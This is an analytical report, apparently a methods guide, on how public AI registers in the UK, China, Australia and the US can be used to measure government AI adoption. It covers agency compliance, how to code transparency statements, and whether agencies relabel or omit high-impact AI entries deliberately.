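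Surveys cannot identify which tools are missing from the repository, so an analyst needs a list of named tools. The Public Law Project, a legal charity, keeps an independent tracker of automated systems in government. The analyst can search the repository for each tool on the tracker, by both department and supplier name. A tool may legitimately have no record because it is purely internal, still in development, retired before the mandate or exempt. Only the tools left after these checks count as missing. They can also help estimate how many tools appear on neither list, using a method covered later.

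### How China's register differs

Pi and colleagues compare the UK records with China's algorithm register, which covers companies' services for the public instead of government tools. They argue that a register can reveal patterns across a whole sector even when individual entries contain little information. The Chinese register had 5,822 entries from 3,787 organisations by November 2025, and about 88% of its registrations concerned generative AI. Registrations surged from mid-2023, when the rules on generative AI took effect, so their growth also reflects both adoption and a change in the register's scope.

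China's register can give early notice of new services because companies must register before they launch one, whereas the UK's usually records tools that are already running. Chinese companies that do not register first can be fined or removed from app stores. DeepSeek first appeared in China's register in June 2024, seven months before it released the model that made it famous.

The incentives also differ. Shenzhen offers subsidies of up to 1 million yuan for each registered algorithm, so some companies may register products that hardly anyone uses. UK teams receive no payment for publishing a record and must spend time getting it cleared. The Chinese count is therefore more likely to overstate use, and the UK count to understate it. Pi and colleagues are right that large patterns can still be visible despite poor entries, but only if the missing entries are fairly random, and in the UK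 they depend on which departments have reached the front of the queue.

### The government's case for phasing

Elena Hess-Rheingans, who worked on the rollout at the Government Digital Service, told the Open Government Partnership that agreement in a meeting "doesn't mean teams will immediately submit their ATRS records". Departments first had to search their organisations for tools, and they needed help. Her team therefore started with departments, then moved on to the more important of the arm's-length bodies. In July 2025 the service began offering public bodies support sessions on finding tools and writing records.

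The scope policy leaves out arm's-length bodies that do not deal with the public, because the government does not want to burden many small organisations that are unlikely to have a relevant tool. This seems reasonable, and probably keeps few records out of the register. Bringing bodies into the register in phases is a bigger problem for measurement, because each new group adds tools it was already using.

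Ministers have resisted making the standard a legal duty. Baroness Neville-Rolfe, answering for the government in June 2023, said that the standard was still evolving and that putting it into law might make it harder to keep up to date. Pi and colleagues conclude that failing to register a tool has no formal consequences, and note that a House of Lords committee had already called for regular review of the entries and some penalty for missing ones.

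According to Murray, a team that requests money for an in-scope tool must commit to publishing a record before it receives the funds. This gives the government some leverage over new projects, so new tools should get their records faster than old ones did. However, a team may not keep its commitment, and the requirement doesn't cover tools that need no new money. An analyst can test whether publication has sped up by comparing the delay between first use and publication for tools that started before and after 2025. If the delay has shrunk to a few months, the number of new records will start to be a fair measure of new tools.

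The House of Commons Public Accounts Committee has made recommendations to the science department on the use of AI in government. Beyond the Vote (2026) summarises a letter of May 2026 in which the department told the committee's chair that it had moved the completion date for one recommendation from January to autumn 2026. The department attributed the delay to considerable changes in strategy and organisation. The delay may not involve the transparency records, but it is a reason not to base forecasts on official completion dates.

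The Government Digital Service's roadmap lists, under March 2026, an evaluation that analysed published records to judge how well they increase public understanding and trust. The roadmap gives no findings. A study of published records cannot show how many are missing, which is what a forecaster most needs to know.

The standard is likely to change again. The science department has had it reviewed by an international group of experts, working with a Montreal research centre, and is considering their recommendations for a future version. Any new version that changes the scope or the phase options will break the series again, so it is worth saving a full copy of the repository beforehand.

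## Using Australia's AI transparency statements

Australia's AI transparency statements are each about a page of prose, with no entries to count, but agencies have to classify their AI using the same official list of uses. An analyst can therefore work out what share of agencies use AI to detect fraud, for example, and whether that share is rising. This shows how widely AI has spread among agencies, but very little about how much each agency uses it.

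### What an agency has to publish

The Digital Transformation Agency's *Policy for the responsible use of AI in government* (2025) requires agencies to publish AI transparency statements. Its first version took effect on 1 September 2024, and agencies had until 28 February 2025 to publish them. The policy binds non-corporate Commonwealth entities outside defence and intelligence, and new entities have three months to comply.

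The Digital Transformation Agency failed to reach a few bodies before the deadline. It told the Australian Accounting Standards Board and its auditing counterpart about the duty to publish a statement on 26 March 2025, and both published theirs the next day. Neither is likely to have started using AI that day, so the date a body published its statement can't be used as the date it adopted AI.

An agency must explain in its statement why it uses AI or chooses not to, how it monitors its systems, how it protects people from harm and how it complies with the policy. It must also give contact details and the date of the last update, but it does not have to name any of its AI systems.

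The classification is the most useful part of a transparency statement for measurement. In it, the agency lists the usage patterns (kinds of task) and domains (areas of government work) that apply to its AI. The six domains are service delivery; compliance and fraud detection; law enforcement, intelligence and security; policy and legal; scientific; and corporate and enabling.

The domains have kept their names, but the government expanded the usage patterns from four to seven during 2026. The Digital Transformation Agency's *Classification system for AI use* defines the current patterns.

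| Current pattern | Place in the earlier list |
|---|---|
| Decision-making and administrative action | Same name, but the earlier definition included any AI that guided a decision-maker; AI must now make a decision or "substantially and directly" inform it |
| Analytics | "Analytics for insights", much the same |
| Image processing | Same name, much the same |
| Workplace productivity | Same name, but it also covered managing workflows |
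| Workflow automation | Part of workplace productivity |
| Strategic support, such as policy drafting and research | No category of its own |
| Coding | No category of its own |

If an agency gives its staff a chatbot and they use it to summarise meetings, draft policy papers and write code, the agency now reports three usage patterns. Under the earlier list it would probably have reported one, workplace productivity. To compare statements from before and after the change, an analyst can merge workplace productivity, workflow automation, strategic support and coding into one category. The merged category is crude, because some agencies may have filed policy research under analytics, but it removes most of the growth caused only by the new list.

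The question about the public also changed. Agencies used to classify uses where people might, "without human review", interact with AI or be significantly affected by it. The Treasury replied that it had no such uses. In *AI Transparency in Practice*, Weatherall, Bello y Villarino and Sinclair (2026) point out that this could mean the public never deals with the department's AI, the effects are small, or a person always steps in. They found similar wording in 19 of the 110 statements they read.

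Under the current standard, agencies answer separate questions about direct interaction and significant effects, and neither question mentions human review. This should make the answers clearer, but they won't be comparable with the old ones. An agency whose officials check every AI recommendation on benefit claims could truthfully have answered "no" before but would have to answer "yes" now. Part of any reported rise in AI that affects the public will come from this rewording.

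### The internal registers

The internal registers that agencies must now keep would be much better evidence than the statements. Version 2.0 of the policy, which took effect on 15 December 2025, introduced them. The Digital Transformation Agency's *Strategy and oversight* allows twelve months, which makes the deadline 15 December 2026, so some agencies are probably still compiling theirs.

The Digital Transformation Agency's *Standard for accountability* requires each register entry to include a description, the type of AI, the lifecycle stage (discover, operate or retire), the usage pattern, the domain and a risk rating. Agencies may publish their registers but do not have to. Even the Digital Transformation Agency, which wrote the rules, keeps its details private, and its *AI transparency statement* refers readers to an internal register. A researcher could try a freedom of information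 request. One request to the agency might cover the whole government, because it receives copies of all the registers every six months.

Totals from these registers would still need careful interpretation. The required fields do not include a start date or a number of users. A use case is in scope only if it meets at least one criterion, such as a risk of more than insignificant harm or the use of personal data. Grammar checkers and most early experiments are out of scope. The Digital Transformation Agency lets agencies treat a general-purpose tool like Microsoft Copilot as either one complex use case or several separate ones, so two agencies with identical software could have very different totals. However, anyone with a series of six-monthly copies could work out when each entry appeared to within half a year, which the public statements rarely allow.

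### How many agencies complied

Estimates of compliance range from 45% to 100%, mainly because researchers and officials disagree about which bodies had to comply.

The 45% comes from *Most Australian government agencies aren't transparent about how they use AI* (Bello y Villarino, Sinclair and Weatherall, 2025), by a University of Sydney team at the ADM+S research centre, which studies automated decision-making. The team started with 224 federal bodies listed by the Office of the Australian Information Commissioner, the privacy and freedom of information regulator. Six months after the deadline, they ran automated Google searches and easily identified only 29 statements. They then searched each body's website, first by software and then by hand, and found links to 101 statements.

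The figure of 29 makes the statements look harder to find than they were. It counts only statements whose text the software could extract, and the software had trouble with PDF files and pages that loaded content late. When the team looked for links instead of text, the same kind of search returned 110 results. But very few agencies followed the standard's recommendation to put a link in their site's main menu, so an ordinary visitor would still have had trouble finding the statements.

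The 45% also understates compliance, as the team acknowledged, because many of the 224 bodies had no duty to publish. The list had a separate entry for the Attorney-General, who has no website apart from the department's. The team could match only 198 entries to websites.

The Digital Transformation Agency responded by sharing its own list with Weatherall and colleagues on 6 November 2025. The list had 92 bodies, and the team understood that the agency considered all of them bound by the policy and compliant with it. But one, the Australian National Preventive Health Agency, stopped operating in 2014, and the team could find neither a website nor a statement for it. Five others serve Parliament, which the team thinks puts them outside the policy. After adding the statements it had missed, the team had 110, including voluntary ones.

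They also listed 30 bodies that might be in scope but whose statements they could not find, so these are only possible failures. The list includes the National Disability Insurance Agency, which the government had encouraged but not required to follow the policy, according to Information Age's *Government agencies fail AI transparency test*. It also includes the Net Zero Economy Authority, which had a statement on the government's mandatory list by March 2026.

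That list was the central page the team had asked for. When it went online, the Digital Transformation Agency (2026) announced that all 94 bound agencies had published statements, along with 20 volunteers. The set of bound agencies had changed slightly since November. For example, the Australian Skills Quality Authority had a statement but was not among the original 92. The Digital Transformation Agency now lists it as mandatory.

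Pan, Gong and colleagues (2026) searched separately for statements in November 2025 for *The Creation and Analysis of Government AI Transparency Statements in Australia*. They started with 194 bodies from government directories, removed defence and intelligence bodies and one that had been restructured, and found statements for 101 of the remaining 173.

| Count | Bodies considered | With a statement | Share |
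|---|---|---|---|
| Bello y Villarino and colleagues | 224 | 101 | 45% |
| The same links, counting only bodies matched to websites | 198 | 101 | 51% |
| Weatherall and colleagues | 208 | 110 | 53% |
| Pan and colleagues | 173 | 101 | 58% |
| Digital Transformation Agency | 94 | 94 | 100% |

These counts include almost the same number of statements, but the number of bodies falls by more than half. Pan and colleagues meant to include only bodies bound by the policy, but they counted nearly twice as many as the government does. Most of their 72 bodies without a statement therefore probably did not have to write one.

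Like the UK's 17 first-phase departments, the 94 agencies are the best group to follow over time. But the Digital Transformation Agency decided which agencies to include, and the 100% figure means only that each one has published something.

### What the statements contain

Pan and colleagues sorted all 2,923 sentences in the 101 statements they studied into ten subjects, such as usage patterns, monitoring and contact details. They found that the median statement has 498 words, about a ninth of the length of a typical mobile app's privacy policy, but is just as hard to read. Reading it requires some university education, according to a standard formula based on word and sentence length.

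Every agency discussed its compliance with rules, but nine of the 101 statements omitted usage patterns, 20 omitted domains and 26 omitted how AI affects the public. These are real omissions, because Pan and colleagues counted even a sentence such as "we do not use AI" as covering the subject. An analyst coding the statements has to record those subjects as unknown.

Only 41% of the agencies defined AI, and the definition affects what an agency reports. The Australian Taxation Office does not consider rules-based analytics to be AI, whereas the UK's transparency records include some rule-based tools. So the tax office may well have automated systems that would need a record in the UK but are missing from its statement.

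Weatherall and colleagues coded whether each of the 110 bodies in their study used AI. Fourteen said they did not, and another five were too vague to classify. The eSafety Commissioner's office, for example, wrote that it "may employ AI" in various functions, which could describe current practice or a plan. The other 91 used AI, so the share is between 83% and 87%, depending on how many of the five unclear bodies used it.

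The range becomes much wider if an analyst includes the 98 bodies in the study's scope that had no statement.

| Treatment of the 98 bodies without a statement | Share using AI |
|---|---|
| Leave them out | 83–87% |
| Count them as not using AI | 44–46% |
| Count them as unknown | 44–93% |

AI use at a body with no statement has to count as unknown, not as zero. The National Disability Insurance Agency had no statement in 2025, but Information Age reported that it was seeking technology to predict the support people would need. The 83–87% figure is reasonable for bodies that publish statements, but those bodies may well use more AI than the others, so it should not be applied to the whole government.

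As in the OECD survey, the overall share has little room left to grow, so growth should be easier to see in individual patterns and domains. The 14 agencies that said they used no AI are also worth following, since an explicit "no" is rare in any register. If four of them report using AI a year later, that is some evidence of new adoption, regardless of how many other agencies publish. But the group is small, and staff at an agency that reports no AI use may still use an AI feature built into their office software.

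### Coding a statement

An analyst first chooses a fixed list of agencies and saves the full text of each statement. Each version of a statement gets its own row, with a column for each of the seven patterns and six domains. A cell is "yes" if the agency reports current use, and "no" if the agency denies the use or gives a list that looks complete but omits it. An omission from such a list counts as "no" because the standard requires agencies to list everything that applies. A cell is "unknown" if the wording is vague or the agency gives no classification.

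Plans to use AI count as "no" for current use, but should be noted because they may become "yes" later. Trials need their own mark because several agencies said they were only piloting AI and would give details afterwards, although the standard makes no exception for pilots.

Some wording is hard to code even when an agency uses the official categories. One statement archived by the APS AI Tracker, a project at the Australian National University, lists the patterns and domains of the agency's "approved" use cases, but an approved use may not have started yet. The sensible choice is to code it as "yes" and flag it, then check whether removing all the flagged answers changes the result.

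APS AI Tracker's *External Reporting Australia* page is a simple example of how the coding works. It profiles a standard-setting body whose transparency statement the tracker first saved on 2 December 2026. Claude Opus 5.5 wrote the profile from that statement. The agency provides Microsoft 365 Copilot to all its staff and uses AI for analysis and everyday office work.

| Column | Code | Reason |
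|---|---|---|
| Analytics | Yes | Listed |
| Workplace productivity | Yes | Listed, with Copilot as the named tool |
| Decision-making; image processing | No | Absent from the list |
| Strategic support; workflow automation; coding | Unknown | The profile appears to use the earlier four patterns |
| Policy and legal; corporate and enabling | Yes | Listed |
| The other four domains | No | Absent from the list |
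| Direct interaction with the public | No | The agency reports no public-facing AI |
| Date on the statement | 26 November 2026 | Given by the agency |
| First saved | 2 December 2026 | Recorded by the tracker |
| Start of AI use | Unknown | Not in the profile |

The three unknown patterns may be easy to resolve from the statement. For instance, the agency uses AI to support research and policy work, which fits the current definition of strategic support. Machine-written profiles are good for a first pass, but a person should read the original statement before entering a final code, and a second person should code a sample independently.

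"Copilot for all staff" belongs in a notes column because it is one of the few hints in these statements of how deeply an agency has adopted AI. It describes who has access to the tool, though, and not how much they use it.

A "yes" from several agencies may also reflect a single decision. Pan and colleagues found that small bodies often rely on a larger department's technology. The departments of the Senate and the House of Representatives and the Parliamentary Budget Office all get theirs from the Department of Parliamentary Services, so one purchase there could add four agencies to the count. GovAI Chat could have a similar effect on a larger scale. The Department of Finance is developing and running this general-purpose tool to give more of the public service access to generative AI, according to its statement in the APS AI Tracker archive. These would be real increases in access but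 not dozens of independent decisions to adopt AI, so it helps to record who supplies each agency's tools.

### Tracking changes between versions

The Australian National University's *APS AI Tracker* saves each statement once a day and keeps every earlier version (Swift, 2025). It began on 11 November 2025, nearly nine months after the deadline, so the original wording of many statements may be lost. In the tracker, "first tracked" does not mean "published" (APS AI Tracker, *Reading the data*). Pan and colleagues' public dataset, also from November 2025, can serve as a second copy of the baseline.

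*How the Australian Government talks about its use of AI*, from APS AI Tracker, reports that the project had logged 436 changes across 112 statements by June 2026. The Museum of Australian Democracy revised its statement most often, with 31 changes, but it is unlikely to lead the government in adopting AI. Most edits are unrelated to adoption, and only the coded answers are worth comparing.

Even a changed answer can be misleading. According to APS AI Tracker's *Australian Communications and Media Authority* page, that regulator has had 11 versions of its statement but only three substantive changes. In June 2026 it rewrote the statement for version 2.0 of the policy. The new version listed generative AI for office work as a current use rather than a potential benefit, and included image processing and data analysis for the first time. The first change is fairly good evidence that the regulator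 had adopted something since the earlier version. The other two uses might be older but newly reported, because the new policy gave officials a reason to describe their AI more fully.

The Department of Home Affairs is a clearer case of late disclosure. Its rewritten statement lists SmartGate, the automated passport gates at Australian airports, as the department's only AI that interacts directly with the public. Travellers have used these gates for well over a decade.

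The date of that rewrite is uncertain too. The department dated it March 2026, but APS AI Tracker first captured it on 28 August, according to the project's *Department of Home Affairs* page. The department may have posted it late, or the project may have missed it when the statement changed from a PDF to a web page. An analyst should keep both dates and treat the change as having happened between them.

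Agencies can also use more AI while writing less about it. In April 2026 the Department of Education removed the examples of AI use from its statement, including sorting correspondence and reviewing legal documents. In the same update it announced that all staff now had Copilot Chat, according to APS AI Tracker's *Department of Education* page. Someone counting named uses would have seen a fall, but should record the missing uses as "unknown" unless the department reports that it stopped them.

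The Australian Federal Police lists broad uses such as translation, transcription and object recognition, but withholds detailed use cases to protect sensitive capabilities, according to APS AI Tracker's *Australian Federal Police* page. The coding can still capture the agency's patterns and domains, but will miss any growth within them.

An answer in wording that other agencies also use is weaker evidence than a sentence about a particular tool, and should be flagged. Swift found that many agencies had adopted the government's model statement almost unchanged, and the tracker rates the Department of Health, Disability and Ageing as having no original text. The department may have copied the model, but smaller health bodies use its technology and may have copied its statement instead. The archive starts too late to show which text came first.

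Two other sources could help fill the gaps. From 10 December 2026, Australian privacy law will require many federal agencies to describe their automated decision-making in their privacy policies, as Weatherall and colleagues note. Analysts can compare those descriptions with the decision-making column if they allow for automated systems that do not use AI. In 2025, a parliamentary audit committee also recommended that the annual census of public servants include more detailed questions about AI. If the census asked how often people use AI, the answers would help measure depth of use, which no agency has to report in its statement.

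## Judging whether under-reporting is deliberate

Forecasters need to know why an entry is missing or relabelled, even though the cause doesn't alter the effect on the count, because it affects how under-reporting is likely to change over time. Mistakes from confusion or short staffing should become rarer as agencies gain practice. Strategic under-reporting (leaving out, delaying or reclassifying an entry to avoid scrutiny or duties) could become more common as agencies use AI for more important decisions.

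### What agencies gain and lose by reporting

The "high-impact" label imposes the largest burden. An agency that deploys high-impact AI must test it first, assess its effects, monitor it, train its operators, and provide a fail-safe and a way to appeal, or stop using it. These duties apply in full only to deployed uses, so an agency can avoid them by changing the label or the lifecycle stage.

An entry can also attract reporters, and it gives campaigners and litigants the name of a system to challenge. While FedScoop was reporting on the inventories, the Department of Transportation deleted an entry about its air traffic office using ChatGPT to help write code. That looks like a reaction to the press. But the State Department still listed a project that it told FedScoop was no longer active, which looks like neglect.

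Agencies also have incentives to report high counts. In a 2025 memorandum, reproduced in the AGORA archive of AI policy documents as *Memo 25-21* (2025), OMB directs agencies to "accelerate the Federal use of AI". It also makes each agency's chief AI officer responsible for promoting adoption, maintaining the inventory and tracking high-impact uses. The official who decides how risky the agency's AI looks is therefore also expected to increase its use.

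Together these incentives favour a long inventory with few high-impact entries. The 2025 release fits that description, but it is weak evidence that agencies under-report deliberately. According to Brookings, the total number of entries rose by 69%, while the share that agencies flagged as risky fell from 16.5% to 12.3%. However, the number of flagged entries grew from 351 to 445, and leaving out NASA's hundreds of research entries raises the 2025 share to about 14%.

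### Five tests

| Test | Expected from strategy | Expected from confusion, new rules or short staffing |
|---|---|---|
| Which uses changed? | Mostly deployed ones, where the label brings duties | Uses at every stage |
| When did they change? | Just before a deadline, while the agency kept using the tool | At any time, or at a deadline because the agency really stopped or reviewed the tool |
| Do similar systems have the same label? | Yes, with whole groups moving to the label with fewer duties | Often not |
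| Are the reasons specific? | No, especially for risky uses | Yes, or equally vague for harmless uses |
| Did the contract continue after the entry vanished? | Yes, for the same tool | No, or it covers other services |

A staff shortage could plausibly explain under-reporting. Brookings counted 318 federal job postings for AI skills in 2024, but only 160 for full-time roles from the start of 2025 to its report in April 2026. It also found that some offices were unsure what to report. A shortage should leave entries on harmless uses about as incomplete as entries on risky ones, so an analyst can check for it by comparing the two.

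### How the risk label changed

In 2024 agencies marked each use as "rights-impacting", "safety-impacting", both or neither. In 2025 OMB merged the two categories into one, "high-impact", which covers AI whose output is a principal basis for decisions or actions with significant effects on rights or safety.

The earlier definition of rights-impacting AI, as quoted by the law firm Mintz (2024), already included "a principal basis", although Brookings describes "principal basis" as a new test that replaced "control or significantly influence". According to another law firm, Seyfarth, "control or significantly influence" came from a separate list of uses that OMB presumed to be rights-impacting. Friedler and Selbst (2025) compared the two sets of rules in *The OMB Artificial Intelligence Memoranda* and concluded that the AI they cover "remains largely consistent". The main differences they found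 in the list were that OMB had dropped election systems and many education systems.

The rule changes therefore explain less of the relabelling than Brookings suggests. But the old test was always hard to apply. Most risky AI informs a person who makes the final decision, and it is often unclear how much that person relies on the AI. Friedler, who worked on the 2024 rules, told FedScoop that the phrase could confuse some officials and give others a loophole.

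In 2025, OMB also added an answer for uses that are "presumed high-impact" but that the agency has decided are not. For these uses, an official must notify the chief AI officer in writing, according to the Office of Personnel Management's guidance, *Use of Artificial Intelligence in the Federal Hiring Process*. Those notices would be much better evidence of an agency's reasoning than the public inventory, and a researcher could request them under freedom of information law.

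### Which uses lost the label

Das and colleagues matched uses between the 2024 and 2025 releases and compared their labels. The table leaves out 15 uses whose 2024 label was blank or unusual.

| 2024 label | High-impact in 2025 | Presumed, but not high-impact | Not high-impact | Blank | Total |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Rights-impacting | 78 | 14 | 10 | 0 | 102 |
| Safety-impacting | 11 | 2 | 4 | 0 | 17 |
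| Both | 139 | 0 | 14 | 0 | 153 |
| Neither | 13 | 44 | 902 | 86 | 1,045 |

Of the 272 uses that agencies had flagged in 2024, 228 (84%) were relabelled high-impact, 16 were presumed high-impact but determined not to be, and 28 were labelled not high-impact. So 44 flagged uses lost the label, while only 13 unflagged uses gained it. If officials had only been inconsistent about borderline cases, about as many uses should have moved up as down. A wish to avoid duties could explain the imbalance, but a stricter reading of the definition or the shorter list of presumed uses could explain it just as well.

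Borderline cases seem to account for many of the downgrades. Agencies downgraded only 9% of the uses they had marked as both rights- and safety-impacting, compared with 25% of those with just one of these labels. Both groups carried the same duties, so an agency that only wanted to escape them had no reason to downgrade the first group less often.

The "presumed" answer also deserves less suspicion than it has received. Of the 61 matched uses with that answer, 44 had been in neither category in 2024. By choosing it, agencies made these uses more visible, because they acknowledged that the uses were on OMB's list and took on a duty to justify their decision.

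The 16 that moved there from the older risk categories fit the strategic explanation somewhat better, since 13 of them (81%) were deployed in both years, compared with 171 (63%) of all 272. But with only 16 cases, the difference could easily be chance. The same comparison for the 28 that became not high-impact would be more useful, and anyone could make it once Das and colleagues release their linked data.

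Agencies gave no reason for 18 of those 28, including all of the ones from Veterans Affairs. OMB required a reason only for the "presumed" answer, so these agencies were following the instructions. The rule is bad because an official who wants to avoid questions can choose the answer that needs no explanation.

The Justice Department had to explain its 32 "presumed" entries, and it used the same sentence for all of them, restating only that the output is not a principal basis for a significant decision. One of the 32 is Accurint, a LexisNexis product that the department had called rights-impacting in 2024. The department described the tool's outputs identically in both years. Other agencies did better, writing at least 68 different texts for 77 justifications.

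One central office may have applied one legal standard to all 32 tools, which would be an innocent explanation for Justice's sentence. According to the Department of Justice's *AI Inventory*, the department had already warned in its 2024 inventory that it would reassess labels on a rolling basis. Still, the sentence gives no reason to believe anyone assessed the tools one by one.

Inconsistent labels for similar systems suggest confusion more than deliberate under-reporting. PATTERN, which scores prisoners' risk of reoffending, was labeled rights-impacting in both of its 2024 entries. In 2025 the Office of Justice Programs labeled it high-impact, but the Federal Bureau of Prisons did not. The two offices may be describing different versions, since the Office of Justice Programs lists its version as agentic AI in use since July 2025, according to FedScoop's *DOJ ramps up AI for legal work,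 crime predictions, surveillance, inventory shows*. The Bureau of Prisons' lower label is still the harder one to defend, because the bureau runs the prisons. But a department trying to hide PATTERN's risks would surely have changed both entries.

Veterans Affairs did something similar with two entries for Vivid medical scanners. Both were rights- and safety-impacting in 2024 and had the same output in 2025, but the department labelled only one of them high-impact. It's hard to see what anyone would gain from labelling them differently.

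Brookings did its own matching and got almost the same result: 175 flagged uses kept their status (85%), 32 lost it and eight gained it. Nine of the 32 were Justice Department law enforcement tools, and the downgraded uses included one that triages threats at FBI field offices. In more than half of the downgrades, the agency's reason was that the AI was not the principal basis for a decision. Both studies used the same public files, so their agreement makes matching errors less likely but doesn't show whether agencies had other motives for the downgrades.

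### The April 2026 deadline

Agencies had until 3 April 2026 to put the required safeguards in place for high-impact AI or stop using it. FedScoop's *AI risk management deadline hits federal agencies. Not all were ready* draws on the updated inventories and on questions to 28 agencies about what they had done, though some did not reply. Veterans Affairs completed the risk answers for 90 deployed high-impact uses and moved four others to "retired" or "pre-deployment". The Environmental Protection Agency removed the high-impact label from a records management system, and the Energy Department removed it from Copilot Studio and Microsoft 365 Copilot at Oak Ridge National Laboratory.

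These changes cluster at a deadline, which we would expect whether agencies were acting strategically or complying honestly. OMB had told agencies to update their inventories by then, so this was when staff looked at the labels again. The rules require agencies to retire tools that lack safeguards. The two agencies that relabelled tools may well have been correcting earlier mistakes, since an office assistant or a filing system is rarely the main basis for a decision about anyone. The changes at Veterans Affairs are harder to judge, because moving a tool back to pre-deployment is accurate only if staff have stopped using it.

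If an agency could not comply with a safeguard, its chief AI officer could legally waive it. But the agency then had to publish a summary and justification of the waiver, whereas it could relabel a use as not high-impact without any public explanation. FedScoop found hardly any waivers. The Energy Department seems to have issued one of the few out of confusion, because it was for a tool at Los Alamos that the department labels not high-impact, and such tools don't need waivers.

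The best argument against widespread evasion is that agencies could ignore the deadline openly. The Departments of Justice, Homeland Security, Transportation, Commerce, and Health and Human Services had not posted updates when FedScoop published its article. FedScoop's *FBI expands AI-powered biometric, facial recognition capabilities, inventory shows* reports that the FBI had not completed the required steps for any of its deployed high-impact uses when Justice posted its 2025 inventory, but still labeled them high-impact. If agencies can leave the answers blank without an obvious penalty, they have little reason to disguise a risky tool as a safe one. Stricter enforcement would give them a reason, so a sudden fall in reported high-impact uses after a crackdown would be more suspicious than the changes so far.

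### Homeland Security's July 2026 update

The Department of Homeland Security updated its inventory more than three months after the deadline. The changes below come from FedScoop's *Homeland Security’s updated AI inventory raises more questions than it answers* (2026). The department did not comment before publication, so the innocent explanations are only possibilities.

| Change | Why it looks suspicious | Possible innocent explanation |
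|---|---|---|
| Customs and Border Protection (CBP) downgraded its Traveler Self-Service Mobile Identity tool | It gave no justification and erased risk answers it had already completed | Staff cleared questions that no longer applied and forgot the justification |
| Immigration and Customs Enforcement (ICE) moved a licence-plate tool from deployed to pilot | Pilots can be exempt from the duties, and the tool had operated since September 2025 | ICE cut the tool back to a limited trial, or had mislabelled a trial as deployed |
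| ICE listed a translation tool as deployed since June 2025 | The inventory had shown it as pre-deployment for months after it went live | Nobody had updated the old entry |
| The Transportation Security Administration (TSA) deleted AskTSA, which helps staff answer the public | A tool in use since 2024 disappeared without a "retired" entry | Officials decided that it no longer met the inventory's criteria |
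| ICE retired Hurricane Score, which predicted whether people facing immigration proceedings would abscond | It had used this high-impact tool since 2019 | The tool did not work well, or ICE could not meet the safeguards and stopped using it as the rules require |

CBP's downgrade is the strongest sign of deliberate under-reporting in this evidence. The change removed duties, and the agency left out a justification that the new label required. Tom Bowman of the Center for Democracy & Technology, an advocacy group, told FedScoop that it might be the most troubling entry in the set. Proving that the under-reporting was deliberate would require establishing why CBP changed the label and whether it had changed how it used the tool.

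Other changes in the same update don't fit a policy of concealment. The department gave a reason for downgrading a visa database, describing it as an advanced search function. The TSA raised another screening tool to high-impact and gave details of its safeguards. ICE's entry for the translation tool was late, but it disclosed the vendor, the risks and the start date. The department had also been partially shut down for more than 50 days around the April deadline, which could explain why some answers were late but not why others were erased.

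### The FBI and Amazon Rekognition

FedScoop noted that the Justice Department's 2023 inventory listed the FBI's use of Amazon Rekognition but the 2024 inventory did not. Rekognition is image and video analysis software that can compare faces.

The 2023 entry was added late. It was missing from the government's consolidated list that September, according to FedScoop's *Justice Department discloses FBI project with Amazon Rekognition tool*. Law enforcement experts advising the president had been surprised by what Justice left out. One of them, Farhang Heydari, called the law enforcement inventories "quite thin" in FedScoop's *AI advisory committee wants law enforcement agencies to rethink use case inventory*.

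The Justice Department said the project, called Tyr, was in its "initiation" phase. The FBI was customising the software to find items such as weapons, explosives and nudity in images. The entry did not mention facial recognition, but it drew immediate criticism from civil liberties groups because Amazon had suspended police use of its face comparison feature in 2020. The FBI therefore had a motive to drop the entry.

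The FBI could also have dropped Project Tyr. The DOJ Office of the Inspector General's *Audit of the DEA's and FBI's Efforts to Integrate Artificial Intelligence* (2024) explains that FBI teams must take planned AI to an ethics council and revise or retire any project that cannot meet its requirements. But OMB's 2024 rules required agencies to keep retired uses in the inventory, so Project Tyr should have appeared even if it had been abandoned.

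The audit suggests two other explanations. The FBI could easily have missed a project that had never got going, because in 2024 it was preparing its first inventory of all its AI, using three new rounds of questions to staff. Or officials may have decided the project was out of scope, because the whole FBI is part of the intelligence community, whose AI is exempt from the public inventory. The Justice Department also withheld some information that year as sensitive for law enforcement, although it preferred to publish partial entries.

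A contract could help decide between these explanations, but only if it covered Rekognition specifically, because the FBI could keep paying Amazon for ordinary cloud computing after the project had ended. FedScoop's reports do not trace any contract.

Justice's later inventories weaken the case for deliberate concealment. Its 2025 inventory lists Rekognition again, now as a high-impact project that the US Marshals Service is still developing or buying. It also lists the Marshals' use of Clearview AI, which is known for collecting billions of face images from the internet. A department trying to hide controversial facial recognition would probably not publish these entries, although the FBI may have made its own decision about Project Tyr.

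### How far intent has been shown

These studies, reports and audits do not prove that any US agency left out or relabelled AI to avoid duties or scrutiny. They contain no admission, internal instruction or auditor's finding that an agency did so. They do show that agencies had motives and easy ways to act on them, and that agencies lowered labels more often than they raised them. An innocent explanation fits most of the changes at least as well as deliberate avoidance does, and CBP's downgrade is the clearest exception.

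It is unclear whether under-reporting in the UK and Australia is deliberate. The unrecorded UK tools may be due to a publication backlog, and many of the Australian bodies without a statement may not have had to write one. The tests above are also hard to apply in these countries, because UK records have no equivalent of the high-impact label and Australian statements need not name any systems. In all three countries, it is more accurate to call an entry that disappears "unexplained" than "concealed".

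### Effects on diffusion data

Relabelling distorts counts of risky AI much more than it distorts totals, because a downgraded use normally stays in the inventory. Flagged uses rose by 27% between the two releases, from 351 to 445. If the matched uses had kept their 2024 status, adding back the 44 downgrades and removing the 13 upgrades would give 476 flagged uses in 2025, a rise of 36%, while the total number of uses would still be 3,611.

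Common commercial tools are an exception, because they need individual entries only if their use is high-impact. Now that the Energy Department has relabelled its two Copilot tools, it may move them to the separate commercial file and delete their individual entries. The total would fall by two even if every employee kept using Copilot. That is a small change, but the entries most likely to be removed this way describe some of the most widespread AI in government.

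Changes to a use's listed stage are a bigger concern for anyone tracking deployed AI, because they can remove a use from the deployed count even if nothing has changed in practice. Veterans Affairs' four uses and ICE's licence-plate tool make five such changes, or about 2% of the roughly 227 deployed high-impact entries in OMB's file, which is tolerable so far. When a deployed use moves back to an earlier stage without explanation, the safest approach is to calculate growth twice, once counting the use as still deployed and once leaving it out.

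Late entries can make adoption look more recent than it was. The three FBI tools clearly labelled as facial recognition all have deployment dates in 2025, although FedScoop notes that the bureau had reportedly used the technology for years. The dates may be correct for new versions, but an analyst who treats them as the FBI's first use would put the start of its adoption years too late.

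## Checking registers against independent evidence of AI use

Agencies may leave AI out of a register deliberately or by mistake, and an analyst cannot tell from the register alone how much is missing. Estimating the gap requires outside evidence, such as other official records, a second list of systems, published documents, staff surveys or contracts. These sources all have biases too, but mostly different ones from the register's.

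### Privacy notices and information requests

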